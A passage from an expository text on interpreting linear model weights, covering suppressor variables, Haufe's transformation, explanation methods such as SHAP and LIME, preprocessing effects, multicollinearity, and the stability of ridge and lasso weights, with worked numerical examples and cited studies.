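The method was tested on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, in which the location of the signal was known. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A lasso penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, but the transformed weights reached between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers gave large weights to an area that contained only noise, and these weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

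The lasso result matters because people often consider a model with few non-zero weights easier to interpret. Such a model is easier to simulate, but one of the few remaining features may be a suppressor, since removing it would make the predictions worse.

Neuroscientists still use the transformation. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on magnetic recordings from 28 adults who were choosing between familiar and new options. They transformed the weights before comparing brain regions, because raw weights can be large where there is no relevant signal. Researchers who train linear classifiers on the internal activity of neural networks have the same problem.

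But the transformation has a cost that the two-sensor example does not reveal. For least-squares models, Haufe and colleagues show that it gives the covariance of each feature with the target, apart from a common scale. The result is what one would get by examining the features one at a time. In the flu example, the two features each have a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is 0.15. Before rescaling, the transformed values are:

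vaccination: 0.25 × (−5) + 0.15 × 14 = 0.85

high risk: 0.15 × (−5) + 0.25 × 14 = 2.75

After the transformation, vaccination is positive again, which correctly reflects that vaccinated people in the example get flu more often. But the transformation has also undone the adjustment that made the vaccine's benefit visible. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns also highlight channels related to the signal only through another correlated process. That may be acceptable for a map of where a signal can be found, but the original weight is more useful to someone deciding about a vaccine.

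### Suppressors and explanation methods

Many people use software that scores how much each feature matters instead of looking at the weights directly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes several of these methods in a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. The paper derives formulas for the best possible classifier, so the results do not depend on a particular sample.

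| Method | What it measures | Suppressor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Change in output when only this feature changes | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature's values | Not zero |
| SHAP | The feature's share of a prediction, based on Shapley values | Not zero |
| LIME | The feature's weight in a linear model fitted around one prediction | Not zero |
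| Smallest change | The nearest input at the boundary between decisions | Changes the suppressor too |
| Haufe's transformation | The feature's covariance with the output | Zero |
| FIRM | How much the average output varies with the feature | Zero |

The methods that give a score of zero all use correlations between features in the training data. The others mostly examine how changing one feature alone affects the model's output.

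A computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that would change a linear classifier's decision, but the answer may not be helpful. In the two-sensor example, suppose the decision depends on whether the signal is positive, and a case has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The nearest point on the boundary is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, so half of the suggested change is in a sensor that does not detect the signal.

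People use LIME to explain neural networks. It approximates the network near one input with a linear model, on the assumption that a person can interpret the linear model's weights. If those weights mislead about suppressors, the explanation of the network will too.

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested such methods on synthetic 64-pixel images. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets at each of several signal strengths. They then scored how well each method ranked pixels with a signal above pixels without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and the permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6, while Haufe's transformation came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. At that strength the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, yet many methods still highlighted a corner of the image that contained only noise. So even when a model is highly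 accurate, the features these methods highlight may have nothing to do with the outcome.

In these tests, however, both papers count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By that standard, a method that correctly reports how a model uses a suppressor fails. The results show that many explanation methods do not identify associations with the target, which is a problem if readers expect them to, but not that the methods misdescribe the model.

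### How often suppressors get large weights

It is also unclear how much this matters outside constructed examples. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) object that Haufe and colleagues chose cases with a weak signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda took five minutes of recordings from electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, which gave them realistic noise on 38 usable channels. They invented an experiment with two conditions and added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition, varying the signal's strength and the number of channels that received it.

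Two kinds of linear classifier gave misleadingly high rankings to channels without the signal, but only when the signal was weak. Even then, these channels were seldom among the ten with the largest weights. Testing the channels one at a time, which some researchers treat as the ground truth, also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that the weights can sometimes indicate where the signal is.

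This is evidence that suppressors need not dominate a model, but it comes from one patient, and the study did not vary the correlations in the noise, which determine how useful a suppressor is. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues showed that the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is −cs₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. The strength of the signal does not affect this ratio. If c = 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the size of the other.

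The results were probably better with strong signals because the classifiers in the experiment used regularization. If the signal is strong enough, a classifier that favours small weights can separate the conditions without cancelling any noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it is hard to tell whether this is true of a given real problem. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is difficult to estimate and may differ between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

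### Is −1 the right answer?

Another reply is that suppressors can have large weights, but that this is not a fault. Räz's distinction between understanding a model and understanding something with the model suggests why. In the two-sensor example, the model does subtract x₂, and the weight of −1 describes this exactly.

The reply is correct about the model, and sometimes a person needs to know how the model works. Suppose an engineer sees the transformed value of 0, decides that the second sensor is unimportant and disconnects it, so that x₂ always reads zero. The model's output is then s + n. With unit variances, its average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than ignoring both sensors and always predicting the average. The engineer could have seen from the weight of −1, but not from the transformed value, that the model depends on x₂.

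Wilming, Budding and colleagues agree that knowing which inputs influence a model can help find faults, but they argue that this is not enough, because the features are correlated and so cannot vary independently. If the heartbeat gets stronger by one unit, both sensor readings rise by one unit and the prediction stays the same. Someone who expects the prediction to fall by one unit is imagining that only x₂ changes.

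That is a good objection to a careless interpretation of the weight, but −1 correctly describes the data as well as the model if we compare only cases with the same x₁, the reading on the first sensor. Among those cases, the ones with one more unit of noise have one unit less of signal.

The choice between −1 and 0 becomes harder when the same numbers come from a different situation. Suppose x₁ is a household's income, x₂ is its spending and the target is its savings. Savings equal income minus spending, so the weights are again 1 and −1. If households that spend more also earn correspondingly more, spending may have no correlation with savings, and the covariances can be identical to those of the two sensors. Haufe's transformation then gives spending a value of 0. But a household that spends one unit more out of the same income saves one unit less, so the −1 is not misleading here.

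| Question | Noise sensor | Spending | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the prediction differ between cases that differ only in this feature? | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| How does the average prediction differ if the other features vary as they do in the data? | 0 | 0 | +3.4 |
| How would the outcome change if someone changed what the feature measures? | 0 | −1, with the same income | −5, if risk group is the only relevant difference |

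The model and the data are enough to answer the first two questions. The question about changing the world has different answers for the noise sensor and for spending, even though the weights and covariances are the same for both, so no calculation from those numbers alone can answer it. The reader also has to know how the measurements arose, for instance that a heartbeat contaminates a brain recording or that spending comes out of income.

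## How preprocessing changes the weights

Two analysts can get different weights from the same features of the same dataset if they preprocess the data differently. Preprocessing includes choosing units, turning categories into numbers and handling missing values. Some of these choices change the weights but not the predictions. Others change the predictions only if the fitting procedure penalizes large weights. The rest change the information the model receives.

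### Recoding that changes no prediction

A linear model cannot multiply "hospital B" by a weight, so analysts turn categories into numbers. They usually pick one category as the reference and add a yes/no feature for each of the others. Suppose patients stay an average of 10 days in hospital A, 12 in B and 15 in C. If A is the reference, the constant is A's average of 10, and each weight is a difference from it, so B's weight is 2 and C's is 5. Some analysts instead use the average of the three hospitals, about 12.3 days, as the reference, which changes B's weight to about −0.3.

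| Reference | Constant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10 | none | +2 | +5 |
| Hospital B | 12 | −2 | none | +3 |
| Hospital C | 15 | −5 | −3 | none |
| Average of the three | 12.33 | −2.33 | −0.33 | +2.67 |

All four models predict the same length of stay for every patient, but B's weight is positive in one, negative in two and absent from the fourth. A significance test on B's weight involves a different comparison each time, so B may be "significant" in one analyst's results and not in another's.

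If a model contains a product of two features, subtracting a fixed number from one of them changes the other's weight, as in the HIV example of the previous section. This step, called centring, can even reverse the sign. Take this model:

y = 2x + 3z − 0.5xz

If we replace z with c = z − 10, the same model becomes:

y = 30 − 3x + 3c − 0.5xc

The weight of x has changed from 2 to −3, but in both versions, one more unit of x changes the prediction by 2 − 0.5z. This is 2 when z = 0 and −3 when z = 10. If z is between 8 and 12 for everyone in the data, the effect of x is negative for all of them, even though its original weight is positive.

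If a model has no product of features, centring changes its constant but not its weights. It still changes how much each feature contributes to a single prediction. The blood-pressure model's prediction of 124 consisted of 65 from the left arm and 59 from the right. If we first subtract 120 from both readings (130 and 118), the same prediction is 120 + 5 − 1. The right arm now lowers the prediction because its reading is below 120.

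Changing a feature's units can change how its weight ranks against the others. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido, 2023) gives the example of a cancer score that includes 0.3 × tumour size in square millimetres and 0.5 × percentage growth since the last test. If we measure size in square centimetres, its weight becomes 30. A reader who ranks features by weight would now put size far ahead of growth, even though a tumour of 20 square millimetres adds 6 to the score in either unit.

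Huber and colleagues conclude that weights on such different quantities give only a "quasi-explanation", because a sum of sizes and percentages has no physical meaning, like a sum of apples and oranges. But each weight converts square millimetres or percentage points into points on the score, which can be added, just as a shop can total a bill for apples and oranges by multiplying each by its price. Their objection to ranking the weights is better, because a weight alone doesn't show how much a feature contributed to the score, just as a price per kilogram doesn't show how much of the bill went on apples.

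To make weights comparable, many analysts standardize each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This multiplies each weight by the feature's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 5 square millimetres for tumour size and 2 percentage points for growth, the standardized weights are 1.5 and 1, so size ranks first. At a hospital where growth varies more, with a standard deviation of 6, its standardized weight in the same score would be 3, and growth would rank first. The ranking therefore depends on which patients are in the data, even if the score is identical.

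Standardizing also tends to favour continuous features over yes/no features, as Andrew Gelman argued in 2008. A yes/no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its standardized weight is at most half the effect of switching from no to yes. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, follow Gelman in treating that switch as comparable to a change of two standard deviations in a continuous feature. They stress that the comparison should be based on knowledge of the data where possible.

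Salih and Wang doubt that linear models are interpretable partly because a standardized weight no longer gives the effect of a one-unit change in the original feature. This is a fair objection to papers that report only standardized weights. If a paper also reports the standard deviations, readers can divide the weights by them to recover the effect per unit.

Without a penalty, these changes don't affect the predictions, because each version of the features is a linear recoding of the other. Both analysts' models can make the same predictions, so least squares finds the same best ones for both. If a model includes a product of features, this holds only if it also includes each feature on its own. A reader can convert one set of weights into the other if the analysts report their units, reference categories, centring values and standard deviations.

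### Units and the penalty on large weights

With a penalty, the same recoding can change the predictions. Ridge regression with one feature, where x and y are both measured from their averages, chooses the weight w that minimizes:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + λw²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

w = Sxy / (Sxx + λ)

Sxy is the sum of the products of x and y, and Sxx is the sum of the squares of x. Suppose x is a length in metres, with Sxy = 2, Sxx = 1 and λ = 1. Without the penalty, the weight would be 2 per metre. With it, the result depends on the unit:

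| Unit of x | Sxy | Sxx | Weight per unit | Weight converted to metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| Metre | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centimetre | 200 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 |

Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight, so the penalty depends on the feature's units. A weight of 2 per metre adds 4 to the quantity being minimized, but the equivalent weight of 0.02 per centimetre adds only 0.0004, so ridge regression barely shrinks it. If the feature is measured in kilometres, the equivalent weight is 2,000, and ridge regression shrinks it so much that the feature has almost no influence on the predictions.

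An analyst who works in centimetres could get back to 1 per metre by making λ 10,000 times larger, and would tend to arrive at this larger value by choosing λ based on how well the model predicts held-out data. Changing λ doesn't work if only one of several features changes units, because all the features share the same λ.

Changing one feature's units can even reverse the sign of another feature's weight. In the previous section's invented flu data, the weights were −5 percentage points for vaccination and +14 for being at high risk. With λ = 1 and both features coded as 0 or 1, ridge regression gives nearly the same weights for the 2,000 people, −4.96 and +13.9. Suppose the database stores high risk as 0.01 instead of 1. The risk feature would then need a weight of 1,400 to have the same effect, and the penalty keeps it far below that. The model therefore behaves almost as if it had no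 risk feature, and vaccination gets a weight of +3.1. With this much data and only two features, an analyst could drop the penalty. But when there are more features than cases, least squares has no unique solution, and some kind of penalty is hard to avoid.

The lasso penalizes the absolute value of each weight instead of its square, so a change of units can remove a feature from the model. With the usual convention of halving the squared error, the lasso weight for a single feature is zero if the absolute value of Sxy is below λ, and (Sxy − λ) / Sxx if Sxy is above λ. If λ = 3, the length above gets a weight of zero when measured in metres, but when measured in centimetres it gets a weight equivalent to 1.97 per metre.

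Most analysts avoid this by standardizing before they fit. *Generalized Linear Models via the Lasso* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to scale every feature to a variance of 1, fit the model, and convert the weights back to the original units. This makes the result independent of the units. But standardizing is only one way to scale features, and Larsson and Wallin show that the choice of method matters even if the features are uncorrelated and the data contain no noise.

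Suppose two medical conditions each add 1 to the outcome in a group of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients have the common condition and 1% have the rare one. With λ = 100, Larsson and Wallin's formulas give these weights, converted back to the original coding:

| What the analyst divides each yes/no feature by | Ridge: common | Ridge: rare | Lasso: common | Lasso: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0 |
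| Its standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Its variance | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After standardizing, ridge regression treats the two conditions alike, but the lasso drops the rare one even though its effect is just as large. Dividing by the variance instead fixes this in the lasso, but with noisy data it makes the weights of rare features vary more from sample to sample. Larsson and Wallin therefore regard scaling as part of the model and suggest choosing it by its effect on predictions, much as analysts choose λ.

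They also fitted the lasso to four real datasets after standardizing the features, and again after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value, choosing λ by cross-validation. They then compared the five largest weights from each standardized dataset with the weights of the same features in the other version. Of these 20 weights, eight became zero, including all five for a set of chemical compounds called triazines, and none changed sign. In a dataset on incomes, all five features stayed in the model with broadly similar weights. All the weights are reported in the original units, so the differences come from the penalty, not the units.

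With a penalty, the choice of reference category also affects the predictions, because the penalty pulls each group towards the reference. Suppose each hospital above had 10 patients and an analyst uses ridge regression with λ = 10, leaving the constant unpenalized as usual. With A as the reference, the model predicts stays of 11.8, 11.9 and 13.4 days. With B as the reference, it predicts 11.1, 12.3 and 13.6. The predicted gap between A and C grows from 1.6 days to 2.5. Because the predictions differ, converting the weights from one reference to the other cannot make the two models match.

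### Changing what the model receives

Binning replaces a measurement with a range, such as "under 15 degrees". Suppose the hotels whose bookings rise and then fall with the temperature take 20 a day at 10 °C, 60 at 20 °C, 60 at 30 °C and 20 at 40 °C, and each temperature is equally common. The raw temperature has a weight of zero. If an analyst splits the temperatures at 15 °C, the warmer days average about 27 more bookings than the colder ones. If they split at 35 °C, the warmer days average about 27 fewer. So the analyst can get a positive weight, a negative weight or a weight of zero, depending on where they put the boundary.

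Taking logarithms changes which differences count as large. Suppose three patients have 1, 10 and 100 units of a gut microbe and severity scores of 3, 8 and 4. On the raw scale, the patient with 100 units is far from the other two and scores below their average, so the weight is −0.012 per unit. With base-10 logarithms, the three patients are equally spaced and the weight is +0.5 for each tenfold increase. If severity always rose with the microbe, instead of rising and then falling, both weights would be positive in a model with no other features. With other features, taking logarithms could still change the ranking of the features' weights.

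Removing an outlier can have an equally large effect. If three patients take doses of 1, 2 and 3 and have symptom scores of 3, 2 and 1, a linear model gives dose a weight of −1, so each extra unit of the drug goes with a score one point lower. Adding a fourth patient with a dose of 10 and a score of 10 changes the weight to +0.92. Whether to keep this patient depends on whether the dose is a typing error or an actual overdose, which we can't tell from these four data points.

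Filling in missing values can bring back a bias that the model was meant to remove. Suppose the risk group in the flu example is missing for a random 60% of people, and an analyst fills the gaps with the average value, 0.5. For those people the model can no longer adjust for risk, and the weight of vaccination changes from −5 to about +0.9. Adding a feature that marks the filled-in values does not help here. If the analyst drops those people instead, the weight stays at about −5, because the gaps are random. If the sickest people were the most likely to have gaps in their records, dropping everyone with a gap could introduce another bias.

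In *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance*, Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues (2025) measured how much transformations matter in real data. They used gut microbes to tell healthy people from those with various conditions, in 24 datasets with more than 8,500 samples. They tried eight transformations, including relative abundance, its logarithm, and whether each microbe was present. Their three models were a logistic regression with an elastic net penalty, which combines ridge and lasso, and two kinds of tree ensemble.

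Logistic regression predicted at least as well when the data recorded only each microbe's presence or absence as it did with any other transformation. But the 25 most important microbes differed between transformations. They overlapped most among presence–absence, the logarithm of abundance and two related log-ratios, and less with relative abundance. Relative abundance also gave poorer predictions, so part of the disagreement comes from a less accurate model. In random forests, one of the tree ensembles, presence–absence predicted at least as well as most of the other transformations but shared only about half of its top 25 microbes with them, so lower accuracy doesn't explain that disagreement.

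Karwowska and colleagues ranked microbes by their average SHAP value, not by their raw weights. Microbes that are abundant in most people, such as *Prevotella copri*, ranked higher when the models used relative abundance, while some rarer ones, such as *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, ranked higher with presence–absence data. For a linear model, a SHAP value is normally the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so changing the units alone cannot affect it. The differences must come from the information in the transformed data or from the penalty. They matter in practice because researchers use such rankings to look for markers of disease.

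If two analysts bin, transform, remove or fill in data differently, their weights for a feature are not comparable, even if it has the same name in both models. If they report their coding, a reader can tell what each weight means but can't convert one into the other. The analysts can still compare predictions. For a patient with 100 units of the microbe and one with 10, the raw model predicts a difference in severity of −1.1, while the logarithmic model predicts +0.5. This is a real disagreement, unlike the one between −3 and +2 for hospital B. Studies that give one dataset to many analysts show how large the combined effect of such choices can be.

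### Explanations of networks and other complex models

Tree ensembles and neural networks don't have a single weight for each feature, so people often explain them with scores such as SHAP values. These scores also depend on preprocessing. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained tree ensembles to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. When they binned age and retrained the model, age moved by as much as 20 places in the SHAP ranking of features for some people.

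That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the dataset has only eight features and the ranking must count every yes/no column made from a category separately. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that splitting one feature into many columns complicates interpretation. Hwang and colleagues themselves point out that an explanation may give high importance to both "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no", which carry the same information.

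More worryingly, they show that preprocessing can change an explanation even when the model stays fixed. They imagine a company that tries to hide from an auditor how much its model relies on race or age by altering only the data that go into the explanation. In data on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the measured importance of race almost to zero. About 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's original decision, so checking for that would not have exposed the change.

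Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a smaller effect on rankings. He trained a random forest on census data, froze it and used SHAP to explain its predictions for 120 people, with age either exact or binned in one of six ways. SHAP involves random sampling, so he also measured how much its scores changed when he reran it. Binning changed the typical score for age by 2.4 to 59 times that amount. Yet the three most important features usually stayed the same, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Unlike Hwang and colleagues, Patel kept each category as a single feature and reported typical changes in rank instead of the largest ones, which may explain much of the difference between their results.

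He also showed that the altered scores are correct, but for a different input. With three equally wide bins, everyone under about 41 enters the model as a 29-year-old. The SHAP explanation for a 40-year-old is therefore exactly the original model's explanation for a 29-year-old who is compared with other people whose ages have been binned.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) measured how preprocessing affects explanations of neural networks, using simulated data where they knew how much each feature contributed. They trained networks on 12 features with different kinds of scaling and category coding, repeated each setting 200 times, and checked how closely the scores from various explanation methods followed the true contributions. The networks fitted about equally well whichever scaling they used for continuous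 features, but methods that measure a feature's contribution from zero became less accurate and less stable when the features were not centred, particularly if their effects were curved. The same happened when categories were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The blood-pressure model had the same problem, since the right arm contributed +59 or −1 depending on what counted as zero. Measuring each feature from its average largely corrected this in the networks, and methods based on Shapley values, which also compare with typical inputs, were accurate throughout. But the simulations had no correlated features or interactions, so the difficulty is probably greater with real data.

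Even a change of units is harder to undo in a network than in a linear model. In a linear model without a penalty, one multiplication converts the input's weight. A network's first layer could also absorb the change by adjusting its weights, without changing any prediction. But training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps whose size does not depend on the units, so a network retrained on data in centimetres may compute a different function from one trained on the same data in metres.

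## How far weights move when linear models are refitted on real data

Two analysts who use the same features and preprocessing will get different weights if they collect different samples. How much the weights differ depends on the sample size and on how well the features predict one another. Statisticians call strong linear dependence among features multicollinearity.

### The variance inflation factor

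When a least-squares model is refitted on new samples, the weight of a standardized feature varies by roughly this amount:

variance of the weight = (σ² / n) × 1 / (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of cases and σ² is the variance in the target that remains once the features are known. R² measures how well the other features in the model predict this one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The factor 1 / (1 − R²) is called the variance inflation factor. If R² is 0.99, the factor is 100, so the weight's variance is 100 times what it would be with uncorrelated features, and its standard error is ten times as large. An analyst would need 100 times as many cases to offset this. By a common rule of thumb, multicollinearity is severe when the factor exceeds 10, or R² exceeds 0.9.

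The formula gives a lower limit on the variance. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* without assuming that the true relationship is linear. They find that the full variance has a second part, which arises because the features also differ from sample to sample. This part is zero in the textbook case of a truly linear relationship with independent errors, and otherwise it can only add to the first.

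### Two physics datasets

Sharma and colleagues then refitted linear models on two datasets. One lists 21,263 superconductors and the temperature below which each loses all electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten summary statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The other dataset describes 40,000 particles in a simulated liquid close to becoming a glass, and the task is to predict how far each particle will move. Its 60 features are six local quantities, such as density and energy, each averaged over ten different distances. Many features in each dataset therefore nearly duplicate one another.

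Researchers drew 500 bootstrap samples from each dataset by picking cases at random with replacement, and fitted least squares to each sample. With ten cases per feature (810 superconductors or 600 particles), a weight's standard deviation across the 500 fits was often at least as large as its average. Most researchers have only one dataset of about this size, so they would see only one such set of weights.

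In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius has one of the largest weights, but its variance inflation factor is about 10,000. Removing a standardized feature and refitting the model raises the average squared error by the feature's squared weight divided by this factor. Even if the weight were 2, removing the feature would raise the error by only 0.04% of the target's variance. Ranking features by weight would put this one near the top, even though removing it barely affects the model's error.

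With 200 cases per feature, the standard deviations were much smaller. The models also predicted the target well, with an R² of 0.735 on unseen superconductors and 0.739 on unseen particles, almost the same as on the training data. But the average weights had hardly changed, and near-duplicate features still had weights with opposite signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and their correlations with the critical temperature have the same sign, but their weights had opposite signs.

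### Why near-duplicates get opposite signs

Two features are enough to show how this happens. Suppose they are standardized and have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and that their correlations with the target are 0.60 and 0.57 (these numbers are invented). The least-squares weights consist of a part that both features share and a part that has opposite signs in the two:

shared part = ½ × (0.60 + 0.57) / (1 + 0.99) = 0.29

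opposing part = ½ × (0.60 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.99) = 1.5

w₁ = 0.29 + 1.5 = 1.79

w₂ = 0.29 − 1.5 = −1.21

The divisors, 1.99 and 0.01, are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between the features. Each eigenvalue measures how much the cases vary along one combination of the features, here either their sum or their difference. Near-duplicates seldom differ by much, so the eigenvalue for the difference is only 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies a small gap by 100.

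The standard error of each weight is about 1.24 with 20 cases, or ten per feature, which is too large to be sure that the second weight is negative. With 400 cases it falls to about 0.28, and the second weight is clearly negative. More data therefore makes the estimates more precise but does not give the two weights the same sign.

These shifts in the weights barely affect the predictions. Changing the weights from 1.79 and −1.21 to 0.79 and −0.21 raises the average squared error by only 0.02, when the target's variance is 1. Sharma and colleagues call directions in which the weights can move with so little effect "soft modes", by analogy with movements in physics that take little energy. Because of soft modes, a model can predict accurately even with inaccurate weights.

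When a model contains a series of similar features, the combinations of those features with the smallest eigenvalues alternate between positive and negative along the series. Sharma and colleagues confirmed this in both datasets. The smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00005 for the superconductor data and 0.00000000000002 for the particle data.

They argue that physicists can interpret weights only if similar features have similar weights. Weights can be correct without meeting this requirement. The weight on mean atomic mass is the change in predicted critical temperature as the mean rises and the geometric mean stays the same. A higher mean then implies more unequal masses, because the two means are equal only if all the masses are. The opposite signs may therefore reflect a real effect of unequal masses, although other features also measure this inequality. A reader who concluded from a positive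 weight on mean atomic mass that heavier atoms raise the critical temperature would miss this possibility.

### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression adds the strength of its penalty, here called α, to each eigenvalue before dividing. This hardly affects an eigenvalue of 1.99, but α = 0.1 makes an eigenvalue of 0.01 eleven times as large. The example above then changes as follows:

| α | First weight | Second weight | R² for the target |
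|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | −1.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | −0.46 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

In this example, the penalty can only lower R², because there is no sampling error for it to reduce. On the two physics datasets, with ten cases per feature, α = 0.1 gave good predictions on unseen data. It also made the weights much more stable and removed most of their alternation between positive and negative.

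Sharma and colleagues also proved that a version of the variance inflation factor for ridge regression cannot exceed 1/(4α) for any feature, whatever the data. With α = 0.025, for example, the limit is 10. In five more datasets, on subjects such as wine quality and the popularity of online news, they found that the largest factor came close to this limit over a wide range of α. An analyst can therefore choose α to make the weights as stable as needed.

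However, the weights then depend on α. In the example, the second weight becomes positive once α exceeds about 0.04, although prediction quality changes little. Sharma and colleagues found that the pattern of weights in real data can also change drastically while accuracy stays almost the same, so choosing α by accuracy, as most analysts do, does not determine which pattern to interpret.

With a very strong penalty, ridge weights become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the target. For standardized features, Haufe's transformation gives the same pattern for least squares. The penalty strength α therefore determines how much a ridge weight reflects a comparison of cases that agree on every other feature, and how much it reflects the feature considered alone.

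Ridge regression also keeps every feature in the model. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described the surroundings of particles in a two-dimensional glass with 276 features. It found that ridge regression reduced the effects of multicollinearity but left too many weights for a physical interpretation. The researchers had to reduce the number of dimensions to get models that were both reasonably accurate and short enough to interpret.

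### Student data with stable signs

Weights sometimes move less than this. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, examined seven public datasets on students. For three of these datasets, they fitted a linear model to 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the students, and recorded how often the ten largest standardized weights changed sign.

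| Dataset | Students | Features | Sign changes among the ten largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open University courses | 32,593 | 44 | None |
| Secondary-school grades | 649 | 56 | Father's education 4%, weekday drinking 3%, others none |
| University course grades | 145 | 31 | Type of accommodation 2%, others none |

These rates understate how much the weights would vary between independent samples, because any two random selections of 80% of the same students share most of their members. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such selections is half the standard error for the full dataset, and least-squares weights behave similarly. The weight on weekday drinking averaged −0.202 with a standard deviation of 0.097, so its standard error is probably about 0.19. If −0.202 were the true value, about 15% of new samples of 649 students would give a positive weight. For father's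 education, the same calculation gives about 12%. Bootstrap samples avoid this problem because they are drawn with replacement, which makes the weights vary about as much as they would across new samples of the same size.

The ten largest weights are also the least likely to change sign, since they are furthest from zero. The secondary-school model has 46 other weights, which are closer to zero and so more likely to change sign.

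The weights were probably also stable because these datasets were not made by computing ten versions of each measurement, though they do contain some exact duplicates. The secondary-school data have one feature for students who want to go on to higher education and another for those who do not. Each is fully determined by the other, so the variance inflation factor is infinite and least squares has no unique solution. Yet their average weights were 0.270 and −0.270, and neither ever changed sign. The even split suggests that the software returned the solution with the smallest weights, so weights can be stable because of a convention in the software. If an analyst removed the second feature, the first would have a weight of about 0.54 and the predictions would stay the same.

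A model whose weights keep their signs can also still predict poorly. The university model explained only about 4% of the variance in unseen students' grades. The secondary-school model explained 24% when Ma and Zhang tested it on random students. But when they trained it on one school and tested it on the other, its predictions were on average worse than predicting the mean. They did not check whether the signs of the weights differed between the schools.

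Ma and Zhang tracked the importance scores of random forests, which people usually call black boxes, across the same selections. In the secondary-school data, the standard deviations of the ten largest scores were 8% to 20% of their averages, compared with 7% to 48% for the ten largest linear weights. In the university data, the scores and weights were about equally variable. So the linear weights were no more stable than the forests' scores, though unlike the scores, they show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

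### Letting an algorithm choose the features

Sharma and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to interpret a linear model should first reduce the number of features. The lasso does this automatically, but which correlated features it keeps can be almost arbitrary.

In the two-feature example, a lasso penalty of 0.1 gives weights of 0.5 and 0. The lasso drops the second feature even though its correlation with the target (0.57) is almost as high as the first feature's (0.60). If the correlations were swapped, it would drop the first feature instead. With 20 cases, chance would reverse the order of the correlations in about one sample in eight.

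The lasso penalizes the absolute values of weights, so weights of 0.5 and 0 have the same penalty as two weights of 0.25, and a slight difference in fit determines which feature gets all the weight. Ridge regression penalizes the squares, so the penalty is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.125 for the second, and it tends to share the weight between the features.

Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, analyzed data on body fat and 13 features, mostly body measurements. They ran the lasso eight times on the same data, changing only the random division into groups for cross-validation, which sets the strength of the penalty. Different runs selected different features. Body weight has a correlation of 0.62 with body fat, but the lasso and two similar methods rarely selected it, probably because other measurements contain much of the same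 information. Its correlation is 0.93 with hip size and 0.87 with abdomen size. A reader who saw that body weight was missing from the model could easily conclude that it has little to do with body fat.

The selection can be even less stable when there are many more features. Hu and Yang cite a 2014 study by Ying Nan and Yuhong Yang in which removing 5% of the cases changed the lasso's selection by more than 15 features on average.

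In 2010, Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed a remedy called stability selection. The analyst refits the lasso on many random subsamples, counts how often each feature gets a non-zero weight, and keeps only the features with high enough counts.

*Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) uses a similar count, but adds random noise to the fitting problem instead of leaving out cases. It fits a separate lasso for each new case, relying mostly on training cases for which a black-box model predicts a similar outcome. For one car with average fuel economy, the lasso selected seven of eight features. The car's weight and model year remained in all 100 refits and three other features in at least 98, but the number of cylinders remained in only 75 and horsepower in 70.

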